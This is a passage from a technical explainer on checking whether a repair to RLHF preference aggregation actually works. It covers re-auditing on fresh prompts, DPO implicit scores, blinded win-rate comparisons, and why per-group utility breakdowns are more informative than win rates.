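In the painkiller example, the maximal lottery does slightly worse than the reward model it replaces, so a developer trying to raise average utility would lower it by removing the reversal of the majority order. Separate rewards do best in both columns, but only because they use information about people that the other methods don't have.

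### Confirming a repair

A developer who picks a repair because it corrected certain pairs can't use those pairs to show that it works. The tester should rerun the audit on new prompts, with new annotators and the same reference order, and count both the pairs the repair corrected and the pairs it reversed.

Nash learning and DPO leave no reward model to audit, so the tester can instead divide the trained model's probability of each panel response by the starting model's. Training favored the response with the larger ratio. For DPO, the logarithm of this ratio, divided by the tilt, is the implicit score up to a constant.

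The tester should next compare what the models write, because, as Halpern and colleagues note, a language model may not have the good properties of the reward model used to train it. The tester should train the old and repaired versions from the same starting model, on the same prompts, and stop them at about the same drift. Otherwise, any difference may come from one having trained harder. People who don't know which model is which then compare their answers. Detecting a true win rate of 55% takes about 783 comparisons, as in the audit.

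A win rate between models is also a majority vote, so it can hide how much people gain or lose and which groups they belong to. Suppose the old model always answers b and the repaired one always answers a. The repaired model wins 60% of comparisons, which looks like a modest gain. Ratings would show that average utility rose from 2.8 to 6. A breakdown by group would show that 60% of people gained 7 points each, 30% lost 3 and 10% lost 1. The breakdown is more useful than the win rate for deciding whether to release the repaired model.
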